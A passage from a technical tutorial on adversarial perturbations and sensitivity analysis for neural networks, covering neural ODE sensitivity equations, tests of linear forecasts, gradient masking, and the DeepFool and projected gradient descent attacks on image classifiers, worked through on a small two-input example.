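The ReLU's missing derivative at zero rarely matters here, because the rate x′(t) does not jump when a unit switches on or off. An activation function with a jump, such as a hard threshold, would need extra terms in the sensitivity equation. *A Comparison of Automatic Differentiation and Continuous Sensitivity Analysis* (Rackauckas, Ma et al., 2018) gives an example of the error from leaving them out. One variable rises steadily until a second reaches zero, then stops. The first variable's final value has a derivative of −0.25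 with respect to the second variable's speed, but the standard sensitivity equation gives 0 because it omits the change in the stopping time.

### The shortest step to another class

Let z be the vector of class scores, j the predicted class and i the class we want the network to predict instead. If Pi and Pj are the corresponding rows of P, a perturbation d changes the two scores by about Pi d and Pj d. Jaroudi and colleagues require that

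c(zi + Pi d) ≥ zj + Pj d,

where c is a safety factor between 0 and 1. With c = 0.9, the forecast score of class i must exceed that of class j by about 11%, which leaves some room for error in the linear forecast. Collecting the terms that contain d gives

(cPi − Pj) d ≥ zj − czi.

As for any scalar target under an l2 limit, the shortest perturbation that meets the condition points along the gradient, here cPi − Pj. Its length is (zj − czi)/|cPi − Pj|, so

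d = (zj − czi)(cPi − Pj)ᵀ / |cPi − Pj|².

The formula needs only the scores and the Jacobian, so we can check it on the two-input example, although that network is not a neural ODE. At (1, 0.5) the margin is 1.5. With c = 1, cPi − Pj is the reversed margin gradient, (−3, 1), and

d = 1.5 · (−3, 1)/10 = (−0.45, 0.15).

The perturbation's length is 0.474, the predicted distance to the boundary. With c = 0.9, the perturbation becomes (−0.53, 0.14), which is about 15% longer and points in a slightly different direction.

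The safety factor works only if the score of class i is positive. If the scores are −0.95 for class j and −1 for class i, then 0.9 times −1 is −0.9, which is greater than −0.95, so the condition holds even though class j still leads. This can't happen in the paper's ReLU networks, where the state starts from pixel values of at least zero and never decreases, but tanh networks can produce negative scores. Requiring a fixed gap between the two scores would avoid the problem.

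In the two-input example, neither perturbation changes the label, because the second hidden unit switches off along the way. The full attack corrects for such changes by taking short steps. It moves a fixed distance along d, returns to the valid range of inputs if necessary, and recomputes x(t) and P at the new point. It stops when the label changes or it reaches its step limit. If any wrong label is acceptable, each step targets the class with the smallest required |d|. With c = 1, DeepFool chooses the class in the same way.

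With c = 1 and steps of 0.06, the attack takes seven steps in the original direction. The second unit is then off, so the Jacobian changes and the attack changes direction to lower both inputs equally. The label changes after ten steps, at (0.47, 0.51), 0.53 from the starting point. The nearest boundary point is 0.50 from the starting point, compared with 0.79 for the boundary along the original direction.

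### The networks and the noise forecast

Jaroudi and colleagues tested both uses of the equation on MNIST, with images reduced from 28 by 28 pixels to 14 by 14. Each network had 150 layers of width 196 and about 5.8 million weights. They trained some networks with a standard stochastic gradient method and others with nonlinear conjugate gradients, in which each update combines the current gradient with the previous direction. This second method comes from the group's earlier paper, *Learning via nonlinear conjugate gradients and depth-varying neural ODEs* (2022). A variant of it uses what they call the Sobolev gradient, which makes the weights vary more smoothly with depth.

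They trained five networks for each combination of training method, activation (ReLU or tanh) and loss (cross-entropy or squared error). Average accuracy on clean test images was between 95% and 98%.

To test the forecast, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each pixel, a perturbation of length about 0.14. They solved the sensitivity equation for this noise and compared k(t) with the difference between the network's states on the noisy and clean images. The forecast followed the measured growth through the layers well. For conventionally trained networks with cross-entropy loss, the plotted difference between forecast and measurement stayed below about 15% of the forecast's length. The scale of the corresponding plot runs to 40% for squared-error loss and to 60% for conjugate gradient training, so the agreement was probably looser in those two cases.

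This supports the claim that we can forecast the effect of a given noise pattern without running the network on the perturbed input. We only need to solve once for x(t) and once for k(t), and the solutions also show at which depth the noise grows. However, random noise lies almost entirely outside the most sensitive direction, so the test gives little information about how accurate the forecast is for an adversarial perturbation of the same length.

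A small forecast also doesn't guarantee a stable label. Jaroudi and colleagues report that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the relative size of the perturbation in tanh networks trained with conjugate gradients, but it also strongly reduced the accuracy of conjugate-gradient networks on noisy images. Weight decay may have shrunk the margins as well, or left more of the remaining change in directions that affect the label.

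### The attack results

The attack used up to 15 steps of length 0.06, so it could move an image by at most 0.9. Jaroudi and colleagues judged that perturbations become visible at a length of about 0.5. They mainly compared the attack with projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient of the loss and returns to the allowed region after each step. They plot the success rates for perturbation limits up to 0.6.

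Their attack succeeded considerably more often on most of the conventionally trained networks. They write in the main text that this advantage disappeared on networks trained with conjugate gradients, and that every attack used the same step length. In the appendix's more detailed comparison, their attack was consistently more successful when both methods used steps of 0.06. With steps of 0.6, projected gradient descent did better on most of the conjugate-gradient networks.

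The result therefore depends on the step length as well as the direction. They chose 15 steps of 0.06 for their own attack and first ran projected gradient descent with the same settings, although they note that it can benefit from longer steps. A fairer test would tune each method separately and add DeepFool, which uses the same direction when c = 1.

Choosing the nearest class at each step worked about as well as running a separate attack towards each of the nine other classes, and was about nine times as fast. For one image of a 5, a perturbation of length 0.16 changed the label in a conventionally trained network. Projected gradient descent needed 0.20. The same attack needed 0.22 in a network trained with conjugate gradients, and 0.24 in one trained with the Sobolev gradient.

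They also tried the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which uses an optimiser to look for a small perturbation that changes the label. The table gives the share of test images on which it succeeded, averaged over five networks:

| Training | ReLU, cross-entropy | ReLU, squared error | tanh, cross-entropy | tanh, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 42.8% | 52.7% | 27.9% | 56.4% |
| Conjugate gradients | 3.8% | 26.6% | 3.5% | 28.2% |
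| Conjugate gradients, Sobolev | 5.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% | 54.9% |

The rates for conjugate-gradient training are probably low because the optimiser failed, not because the networks are robust. Jaroudi and colleagues found it hard to limit the size of this attack's perturbations, and some had a length above 2. Almost every image has a large perturbation that changes its label, since we could turn the image into a different digit. In the settings with rates below 6%, the successful perturbations had an average length of only 0.09 to 0.13, so the attack may have worked only on images already close to a decision boundary.

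Other neural ODEs have also looked more robust than they were. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) replaced the first layer of a residual network with an ODE block designed for stability. Without adversarial training, the network still classified 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a 20-step gradient attack. They found that solvers with adaptive step sizes keep such attacks from getting useful gradients, but this did not hinder the Carlini–Wagner attack or an attack that uses no gradients. Fixed Euler steps should not have this fault, but it is a good reason to try several attacks before calling a neural ODE robust.

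### What the equation costs

Unlike the noise forecast, the iterative attack requires running the network on perturbed inputs. After each step, it solves the equation for x(t) from the perturbed input to check the label and compute the next P. A successful attack of ten steps therefore runs the network on ten perturbed images. Only the first step's direction is computed from the original input alone.

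Jaroudi and colleagues acknowledge that one could get P by differentiating the output with respect to the input. They prefer the sensitivity equation because of "the number of nonlinear operations needed to find P", but give no timings for either method. Automatic differentiation can also compute the slope of each activation once and reuse it, so it is unclear where the saving would come from.

The attack doesn't need P in any case. For a chosen class i, it needs only the vector cPi − Pj, which one backward pass can supply. In continuous form, the backward pass solves the adjoint equation,

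λ′(t) = −W(t)ᵀ(s′(W(t)x(t) + b(t)) ⊙ λ(t)),

from t = T back to t = 0. We start with λ(T) equal to c in entry i, −1 in entry j and 0 elsewhere. To see that this works, take any solution k(t) of the sensitivity equation and differentiate the dot product λ·k. The two resulting terms are −λ·(DWk) and λ·(DWk), which cancel, so λ·k is the same at every depth. Hence

λ(0)·k(0) = λ(T)·k(T) = (cPi − Pj)k(0).

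Since this holds for every k(0), λ(0) is the required vector. Jaroudi and colleagues already solve this adjoint equation when they train their networks, but they set λ(T) to the gradient of the loss.

We can estimate the difference in computation by counting multiplications by the weights. With 150 layers of width 196, a forward pass takes about 5.8 million multiplications, and so does a backward pass for a single vector. Carrying all 196 columns of K through the network takes about 1.1 billion. If all ten classes have to be compared, ten backward passes give every row required and take about 58 million multiplications, roughly a twentieth as many as carrying K.

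The backward pass also needs the states x(t). Storing them is easy here, since 150 layers of 196 values make only 29,400 numbers. For larger networks, Chen and colleagues avoid storing the states by solving for x(t) backward together with λ(t). In their MNIST experiment, the backward pass needed about 0.8 times as many evaluations of the network's rate of change as the forward pass. Earlier versions of their paper reported a ratio of about 0.5 because of a logging error.

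Rackauckas and colleagues also found automatic differentiation faster on four models that use other differential equations, including models of chemical reactions and the behaviour of a drug in the body. On all four, forward differentiation of the solver's own steps took less time than solving the forward sensitivity equations. The smallest gap was 120 microseconds against 180, and the largest was 0.65 seconds against 140, partly because the sensitivity equations used a full matrix where most entries were zero. Adjoint equations became faster than forward differentiation once the system was large enough.

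These timings are for derivatives with respect to model parameters, and they are less relevant to a solver with fixed Euler steps, where solving the forward sensitivity equation involves essentially the same arithmetic as forward differentiation. The sensitivity equation is still useful for following a known noise pattern through the network, which requires only a single vector k(t) rather than the whole matrix.

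### Larger networks

The experiments covered only small, fully connected networks. Jaroudi and colleagues say that memory and training time make it hard to use larger images, and suggest convolutional layers and graphics processors as the next step. The state has the same width as the input, so for an image with 150,528 values, each fully connected layer would have about 23 billion weights, which take up roughly 90 gigabytes in single precision. Convolutional layers would remove most of these weights by reusing a small set across the image. P would still have 23 billion entries, but the backward pass would not need to form it.

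Later research on the robustness of neural ODEs has mostly focused on training or redesigning the networks, and no one appears to have scaled up this attack. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) uses convolutional networks, but it changes their training to make them more robust. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) starts from a bound on the distance between two solutions, expressed as a multiple of the distance between their inputs. Kuehn and Wöhrer solve the same equation as Jaroudi and colleagues, also starting from the identity, but their experiments have only two inputs.

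## Testing how far the linear forecast holds

The Jacobian at x does not indicate how large a perturbation can be before the linear forecast fails. To find out, we apply the perturbation at several sizes, run the network, and compare the actual change in the output with the forecast. This takes about a dozen forward passes, which can run as one batch, so it is almost always worth doing.

### Comparing predicted and actual changes

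Let v be the computed direction, scaled to size 1 in the chosen norm. For each size t, the forecast is t·J v and the actual change is f(x + tv) − f(x). The relative error is the length of the difference between the two, divided by the length of the forecast. We test sizes from well below the size of interest to somewhat above it, and repeat the test with −v. We then report the size at which the relative error passes a stated limit, such as 10%. If clipping to the valid input range changes the perturbation, the forecast must use the clipped perturbation.

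For the two-input example, the margin-lowering direction under l2 is (−0.949, 0.316), and the test gives:

| Size | Forecast change in margin | Actual change | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0% |
| 0.2 | −0.63 | −0.63 | 0% |
| 0.4 | −1.26 | −1.25 | 1% |
| 0.474 | −1.50 | −1.30 | 13% |
| 0.8 | −2.53 | −1.51 | 40% |

The second hidden unit switches off at a step size of 0.395, and the forecast's error passes 10% at 0.45. The forecast margin reaches zero at 0.474, but the actual margin there is still 0.2. In the opposite direction both units stay on, so the forecast is exact at every step size.

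The l-infinity direction (−1, 1) does worse. The forecast puts the boundary at a perturbation size of 0.375, but the margin there is still 0.5. The second unit switches off at 0.25, and beyond that the margin depends only on x1 + x2. This perturbation leaves that sum unchanged, so no step in this direction changes the label, however long. Yet lowering x1 alone by 0.5 takes the input to the boundary.

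A plot of actual against predicted change helps identify the cause of an error. The points lie on the diagonal as long as the forecast holds. A gradual bend away from the diagonal suggests curvature, and a kink suggests that a unit has switched. If the points follow a line with a different slope even for the smallest changes, the derivative is probably wrong.

For a smooth function we can test the derivative more strictly, because halving a small step should divide the linear forecast's error by four. dolfin-adjoint's *Verification*, part of the documentation for a package that differentiates simulations, gives an example where four halvings cut the error from 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of 242, close to the expected 256. If the error only halves each time, the derivative is wrong. tlm_adjoint's *Verifying derivative calculations* warns that the pattern may not appear if the steps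 are too large or too small, as with the central difference.

### What the two signs show

The forecasts for v and −v are equal and opposite, so they cancel when we add the two actual changes. What remains is the sum of the two errors. Gilmour, Smith and Buizza (2001), in *Linear Regime Duration*, turned this into a measure for weather models. If δ⁺ and δ⁻ are the two actual changes, their relative nonlinearity is

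Q = ‖δ⁺ + δ⁻‖ / [½(‖δ⁺‖ + ‖δ⁻‖)].

For the margin in the example at size 0.474, the changes are −1.3 and 1.5, so Q = 0.2/1.4 = 0.14.

Q can be computed without derivatives, which is convenient when J is hard to compute, but for the same reason it can't be used to detect errors in J. Q can also be zero when the forecast is wrong, because the errors for the two signs can cancel, as Gilmour and colleagues point out. For f(x) = x³ at x = 0, the forecast change is zero and the actual changes are t³ and −t³, so Q is zero although the forecast misses the entire effect. We should therefore compare the actual change for each sign with its own forecast, and use Q as an additional check.

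In a deep network, we can also compare the predicted and actual growth of a perturbation one layer at a time to see where the forecast starts to fail. Rothauge and colleagues did this for each block of layers in the last stage of ResNet-110.

### Activation regions in ReLU networks

An activation region is a set of inputs for which the same hidden units are on. Inside it, every ReLU has a fixed slope, so the network is exactly linear apart from a constant. An input x stays in the region as long as each hidden unit's value before the ReLU, z, keeps its sign. Since z is also linear inside the region, each sign condition restricts x to one side of a flat boundary, so the region is a convex polyhedron.

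For a unit in the first hidden layer with weights w and bias b, the distance from x to the switching boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖q,

where the lq norm is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. In the example, the second unit has w = (1, −1) and z = 0.5, so its boundary is 0.5/√2 = 0.354 away under l2 and 0.5/2 = 0.25 away under l-infinity. The first unit's boundary is three times as far away. Every perturbation shorter than 0.354 therefore has an exact forecast. The margin-lowering direction meets the boundary later, at 0.395, because it crosses at an angle.

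*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives the formula for all layers and uses it to prove robustness around some inputs. This formula replaces w with the gradient of z with respect to the input and takes the smallest distance over all hidden units. In a deeper network, the first-layer distance is only an upper limit on how far the linear region extends, because a unit in a later layer may switch sooner.

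A single direction is easier to check. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) uses the fact that inputs with the same units on form a convex region, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If the same units are on at x and at x + d, the forecast is therefore exact everywhere in between. One forward pass at x + d is enough to check this, and repeated bisection finds the step size at which the first unit switches.

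In trained networks these regions are tiny. Lee and colleagues measured them for a fully connected MNIST network with 98% accuracy. The median l2 distance to the nearest switching boundary was 0.0006, the largest among 10,000 test images was 0.0091, and no two test images shared a region. On a different MNIST network, Zhao and colleagues needed perturbations with an average length of 1.8 to change the label, about 3,000 times that median. A training penalty that pushes the boundaries away raised the median to 0.0092 without loss of accuracy, and to 0.0297 with a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy, but even 0.0297 is far shorter than the perturbations that changed the label.

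Fortunately, the forecast doesn't collapse at the first switch. In a network with one hidden layer, suppose a unit contributes to the output with weight a. If it switches off, the forecast continues to count its input z after z has become negative, while its true contribution is zero. If it switches on, the forecast leaves out a positive z. In both cases the actual output exceeds the forecast by a|z|, so

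error = Σ a|z|, summed over the units that have switched,

with each z taken at the perturbed input. The second unit in the example contributes to the margin with weight 2. After the l2 step of 0.474 its z is −0.1, which gives the error of 0.2, and after the l-infinity step of 0.375 its z is −0.25, which gives 0.5.

Each term starts from zero, so a unit that has only just switched adds little to the error. In a wide network, the number of switched units and their average |z| should both grow roughly in proportion to the step. We therefore expect the total error to grow roughly with the square of the step, as it does in a smooth network, or more slowly if terms of opposite sign cancel.

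### The remainder bound for smooth networks

In a network with smooth activation functions, J changes gradually as the input moves. Suppose that between x and x + d it changes by at most L times the distance moved, measured in the operator norm for l2. The actual change in the output is the sum of many small changes along the path, each determined by the local Jacobian. At a fraction s of the way, the local Jacobian differs from J by at most Ls‖d‖. Adding up the resulting errors from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

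‖f(x + d) − f(x) − J d‖ ≤ ½ L‖d‖².

Suppose a scalar target has gradient g and the magnitude of its curvature is at most L. For a step of length t along g, the linear forecast is a change of t‖g‖. The error is at most Lt²/2, so the error relative to the forecast is at most Lt/(2‖g‖). This stays below 10% as long as t is less than 0.2‖g‖/L.

In the two-input example, the predicted probability of class 1 is a smooth function as long as both hidden units stay on. Its gradient has length 0.472, so the linear forecast for a step of 0.1 along the margin-lowering direction is a drop of 0.0472. Its curvature is at most 0.962, so the forecast error is at most 0.0048. The actual drop is 0.0519, so the error is almost as large as this bound. Halving the step reduces the error from 0.0048 to 0.0012, a factor of four as expected.

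The relative error reaches 10% at a size of 0.45 for the margin, but at about 0.1 for the probability. The network, input and direction are the same in both cases, so a tested range applies only to the output measure used in the test.

We rarely know L for a large network, and upper bounds computed from the weights are often too high to be useful. We can instead estimate L from a measured error as 2·error/‖d‖². This estimate is good enough to predict the error for perturbations of similar size in the same direction, but it doesn't bound the error in other directions.

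### Errors in other directions

A good result along v does not rule out a different perturbation of the same size with a much larger effect than its forecast. To look for one, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, searched for the perturbation with the largest forecast error. If ℓ is the training loss, their local linearity measure is

γ = the largest |ℓ(x + d) − ℓ(x) − d·∇ℓ(x)| over all d of size at most ε.

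No allowed perturbation can then change the loss by more than its forecast change plus γ. Finding γ requires an optimiser, which was run for 50 steps. If the search stops too early, it underestimates γ.

They measured γ for CIFAR-10 classifiers during adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples newly made for each batch of images. Each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. γ was about 10 when the examples were made with one or two gradient steps, and about 0.1 with four or more. A cross-entropy loss of 10 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.00005, so an error of 10 can be the difference between a confident right answer and a confident wrong one.

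Qin and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on γ, which makes the loss more linear. Under a weak attack, one such network classified 54.2% of images correctly, and an adversarially trained network classified 56.8% correctly. Under their strongest attack, the figures were 51.1% and 48.8%. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points for the penalized network and 8 for the other, which suggests that derivatives give a more accurate picture of a network when its loss is nearly linear.

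*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured a similar error on 10,000 ImageNet images, using random perturbations instead of the worst ones. Two robustly trained networks had errors about a hundred times smaller than those of an ordinary network. For the one trained with a penalty on its gradient, the mean error was 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, but the geometric mean was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. A small share of images must therefore account for most of the mean, so anyone testing many inputs should report the spread as well.

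### Gradient masking

A network's derivatives can be correct but useless for finding the perturbations that change its predictions. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a network look insensitive when it is not. For example, when a network is very confident, its softmax saturates and the loss gradient can round to zero.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three other forms of gradient masking. Gradients are shattered when an operation has no useful derivative, and stochastic when the network or its preprocessing is random, so that each run gives a different gradient. They can also vanish or explode in very deep computations. Seven of nine defences against adversarial examples published at the 2018 ICLR conference relied on one of these effects. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven completely and the other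 partially.

Suppose we round both inputs of the two-input network to the nearest 0.1 before the first layer. The Jacobian is then zero at (1, 0.5), so the linear forecast is no change for any perturbation. But moving to (0.9, 0.6) lowers the margin from 1.5 to 1.1. We can repair the derivative by rounding in the forward pass and treating the rounding as the identity in the backward pass. This restores the gradient (3, −1), which correctly predicts the drop of 0.4. Athalye and colleagues use the same method, with a smooth approximation in place of any step that has no useful derivative. For networks with random steps, they average the gradient over many runs.

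People often round a network's weights and activations to low precision to save memory. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that this rounding alone can make a network appear resistant to gradient attacks. An attacker can still compute the perturbation on the full-precision version and apply it to the rounded one.

Comparing the predicted change with the actual change can miss gradient masking. If the gradient is zero, there is no direction to test, and if it points in a harmless direction, the predicted and actual changes may both be small. We therefore need perturbations from another source, such as random search or a similar network without the suspected fault. If these change the output much more than a perturbation of the same size in the computed direction, the derivatives are misleading.

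Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative attack.
- Attacks that don't use the network's derivatives succeed more often than attacks that do.
- Some inputs survive even when the attack may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Allowing larger perturbations does not raise the success rate.

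Gradients can be unreliable even when none of these signs appear. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence based on random noise whose robustness comes mainly from masked gradients, which the checklist fails to reveal. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that masking is a matter of degree and proposes measuring it with metrics that take little compute instead of a yes-or-no test. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, no single procedure yet handles deterministic systems, random systems, multimodal systems (which combine inputs such as images and text) and AI agents all at once.

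A common check for masked gradients is SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the outputs at randomly perturbed inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied it to a range of classifiers on small greyscale images. SPSA was weaker than the ordinary gradient attack on all but one type of classifier, which the study concludes has masked gradients. The result for that type is strong evidence of masking, but the results for the others are only weak evidence against it. Most of the estimates used 16 samples, and with 784 pixels such an estimate has a cosine of only about 1/7 with the true gradient, so we would expect SPSA to be the weaker attack even if the gradients were partly masked.

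### How gradients turn as the input moves

We can also test the forecast by computing the gradient again after a small step. If the two gradients point the same way, the original direction is still useful. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison during projected gradient descent.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained three copies of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. One copy had ordinary training. The other two had adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 0.1 and 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of test images that each network classified correctly, without an attack and under a 20-step attack with three random starts:

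| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.1 | Attack of size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then recorded the gradients along one attack path for each of 3,000 correctly classified images per network, using a size limit of 0.1. At the first step, which moves each pixel by at most 0.025, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The more robust network's gradients were therefore much less stable, and a direction computed at the starting point would be out of date after a quarter of the allowed change.

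Durgule also found that the loss rose to similar levels, 0.39 and 0.44, in the two adversarially trained networks, and concluded that loss curves do not reliably separate strong from weak robustness. But these curves come from attacks of size 0.1, at which the two networks are almost equally robust, so we should expect similar curves. The cosine result is more convincing because the cosines differ greatly even at that size. Still, the study covers only one dataset and one small architecture, and it includes no gradient-free attack to check for masking.

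*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of unstable gradients hiding a weakness. The paper compares image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with the same architectures trained by ordinary supervised learning. During reinforcement learning, the network picks a label at random, half the time according to its predicted probabilities and half the time from all labels equally. It receives a reward if the label is correct.

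A six-layer convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 with reinforcement learning and with supervised learning, reaching 88.5% and 90.7% accuracy without an attack. Under 250 steps of projected gradient descent with an l2 limit of 7, accuracy fell to 55.8% and 5.0%, respectively. During the attack, the cosine between successive gradients was about −0.2 for the reinforcement-learned network and 0.8 for the supervised one, and the gradient lengths were about 0.1 and 0.6. On the original images, the average lengths were 1.95 and 2.16, a difference of only 10%, so measuring the gradient only there would have missed most of the contrast.

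Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them, and their results show several of the warning signs of masking. An l2 limit of 7 allows an average change of about an eighth of the full range per pixel value, so a working attack should succeed on nearly every image. Yet raising the limit from 0.5 to 7 lowered the reinforcement-learned network's accuracy only from 71% to 56%. The strongest sign is that this network correctly classified 48.8% of the adversarial examples computed from its own gradients, but only 8.3% of those computed on the supervised network.

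Other attacks also removed most of the difference between the two networks. With an l-infinity limit of 8/255, projected gradient descent left the reinforcement-learned network with 15.8% accuracy and the supervised one with 13.4%. After the first attack in AutoAttack, which adapts its step size, the figures were 16.7% and 15.4%. Both networks did better against this supposedly stronger attack than against projected gradient descent, so the settings may not have been equivalent, and it is safer to compare the two networks under the same attack than to compare results across attacks.

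Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more lasting benefit on CIFAR-10. The combined network kept 36.3% accuracy after AutoAttack's first attack, compared with 24.9% for supervised adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the combined network did slightly worse, with 18.0% accuracy compared with 19.0%.

The cosines also give a rough estimate of how quickly the linear forecast fails. If two successive gradients have equal length and a cosine of c, they differ by √(2 − 2c) times that length. After a step of at most 0.3, this difference is 63% of the gradient's length for the supervised network and 155% for the reinforcement-learned network. In absolute terms, the supervised network's gradient changes more because it is about six times as long. The reinforcement-learned network therefore appears to have less curvature, but its forecast is accurate over a shorter range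 because the relative error depends on curvature divided by gradient length.

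## Comparing the result with iterative attacks

A one-step attack uses derivatives at the original input only, so it can't account for how they change as the input moves away from it. An iterative attack takes a step, recomputes the derivatives at the new input, and continues from there, so each step is a small linear sensitivity analysis. If an iterative attack finds a much more damaging perturbation of the same size, the direction computed at the original input was a poor guide at that size.

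### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to measure how easily small perturbations fool large image classifiers. Their algorithm treats the classifier as linear at the current input, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear classifier, and repeats. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the steps. If j is the original class and z the vector of class scores, then at each input:

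1. For every other class i, compute the lead zj − zi and the vector wi = ∇zi − ∇zj.
2. Choose the class with the smallest ratio |zj − zi| / ‖wi‖, which is the distance to its linearised boundary.
3. Add |zj − zi| wi / ‖wi‖² to the input.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise return to step 1.

The two-input example has only one rival class, so the first step is the one-step perturbation found earlier, (−0.45, 0.15). Its length, 0.474, is the one-step estimate of the distance to the boundary. This step moves the input to (0.55, 0.65), where the second hidden unit is off and the margin is still 0.2. The gradient there is (1, 1), so the second step is −0.2 · (1, 1)/2 = (−0.1, −0.1). This brings the input to (0.45, 0.55), where the margin is zero and any further movement in the same direction changes the label. The total perturbation is (−0.55, 0.05), with length 0.552.

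The nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.500 from the original input. The boundary near this input has two straight pieces, 3x1 − x2 = 1 where x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 = 1 where x1 < x2. Projecting the input onto the two full lines gives (0.55, 0.65) and (0.75, 0.25). Neither point is on the part of its line that belongs to the boundary, so the nearest point is the corner where the pieces meet.

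The one-step estimate is therefore 5% too short and DeepFool's perturbation is 10% too long. DeepFool overshoots because each step is the shortest from the current input, not from the original one. The attack by Jaroudi and colleagues, which takes shorter steps, reaches the boundary at 0.53. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepFool as a heuristic that works very well in practice but doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation.

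### Projected gradient descent

DeepFool lets the perturbation grow until the label changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead fixes a size limit ε and looks for the perturbation within it that raises the loss most. Under an l-infinity limit, each step is

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α sign(∇L(x(t)))],

where α is the step size and Π moves each entry back to within ε of its original value. A single step from the original input with α = ε is the fast gradient sign method. According to Balda and colleagues, an earlier attack had already repeated the sign step, and PGD added a randomly chosen starting point.

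*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that attacks based on first derivatives are in some sense universal, because nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses first derivatives too. If PGD fails from many starting points, other gradient-based attacks will probably fail too. This argument rests on experience with optimisers and is not a proof.

In the two-input example, suppose that ε is 0.6 under l-infinity. The fast gradient sign method moves the input to (0.4, 1.1), where the margin is 0.5, so the label doesn't change. PGD from the original input with α = 0.2 gives:

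| Step | Input | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.7 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.1 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.5) | −0.1 |

The first two steps go in the same direction as the one-step attack. After the second step, the second hidden unit is off and the gradient has changed from (3, −1) to (1, 1), so the attack starts to lower both inputs. The label changes at the fourth step.

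If ε is 0.4, no allowed perturbation changes the label. PGD then eventually alternates between (0.6, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.5), which both have a margin of 0.3. The smallest margin within the limit is 0.2, at (0.6, 0.6), but the fixed step size makes the attack step over that point each time.

### What each method costs

The table counts the passes needed to find a perturbation. Checking whether it changes the label may take one more forward pass.

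| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Where it takes derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 1 | 1 | The original input |
| k rounds of power iteration | 1, plus k derivative passes | k | The original input |
| k steps of PGD | k | k | A new input at each step |
| k steps of DeepFool, K classes | k | k(K − 1) | A new input at each step |

A forward derivative pass takes about as much computation as running the network, so k rounds of power iteration take about as much as k steps of PGD. But the direction found by power iteration can be reused for every perturbation size in the linear range, while PGD needs a new run for each size limit.

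For a scalar target such as the margin, the one-step attack takes much less computation than either. Repeating it at the original input would not improve the result, because the dual-norm formula already gives the exact answer for the linearised network, so extra steps help only if the derivatives change from one step to the next.

### When gradient ascent becomes power iteration

Roth and colleagues proved that PGD and power iteration are the same calculation under certain conditions. They call the attack projected gradient ascent because it maximises its objective, which in their theorem is the length of the change in the logits, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖q. Here x′ is within an lp distance of ε from x, and p and q can each be 1, 2 or infinity. The theorem assumes that all inputs within this distance belong to one activation region, and it takes the limit of an infinitely large step size.

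Following one step under l2 norms shows why this is true. The gradient of the target at x′ is Jᵀu, where u is the current output change scaled to unit length. Inside one activation region, J is constant, so the output change is J times the current perturbation. Computing the gradient therefore multiplies the perturbation by J and then by Jᵀ, like one round of power iteration. The attack adds a multiple of this gradient to the old perturbation and scales the sum back to the allowed size. If that multiple is very large, the old perturbation has a negligible effect on the sum.

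In the two-input example, a limit of ε = 0.3 keeps both hidden units on. If the current perturbation is (0.3, 0), the output change is (0.9, 0), so u is (1, 0) and the gradient is (3, 1). A very large step gives 0.3 · (0.949, 0.316), which points in the direction that power iteration reached after one round from the same start. A step of length 0.1 turns the perturbation by only 4.6 degrees instead of 18.4, but repeated steps converge to the same direction as repeated rounds of power iteration. The attack can't start at x itself because the output change there is zero and its length has no gradient.

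By the same theorem and under the same conditions, training a network on these perturbations is equivalent to penalizing the operator norm of J at each training input.

In practice, the conditions do not hold exactly. Activation regions are usually far smaller than the perturbations of interest, but Roth and colleagues argue that the result holds approximately wherever J stays nearly constant. The step size α is also finite, but in their experiments the robustness gained from adversarial training levelled off as α grew and changed little even at very large values.

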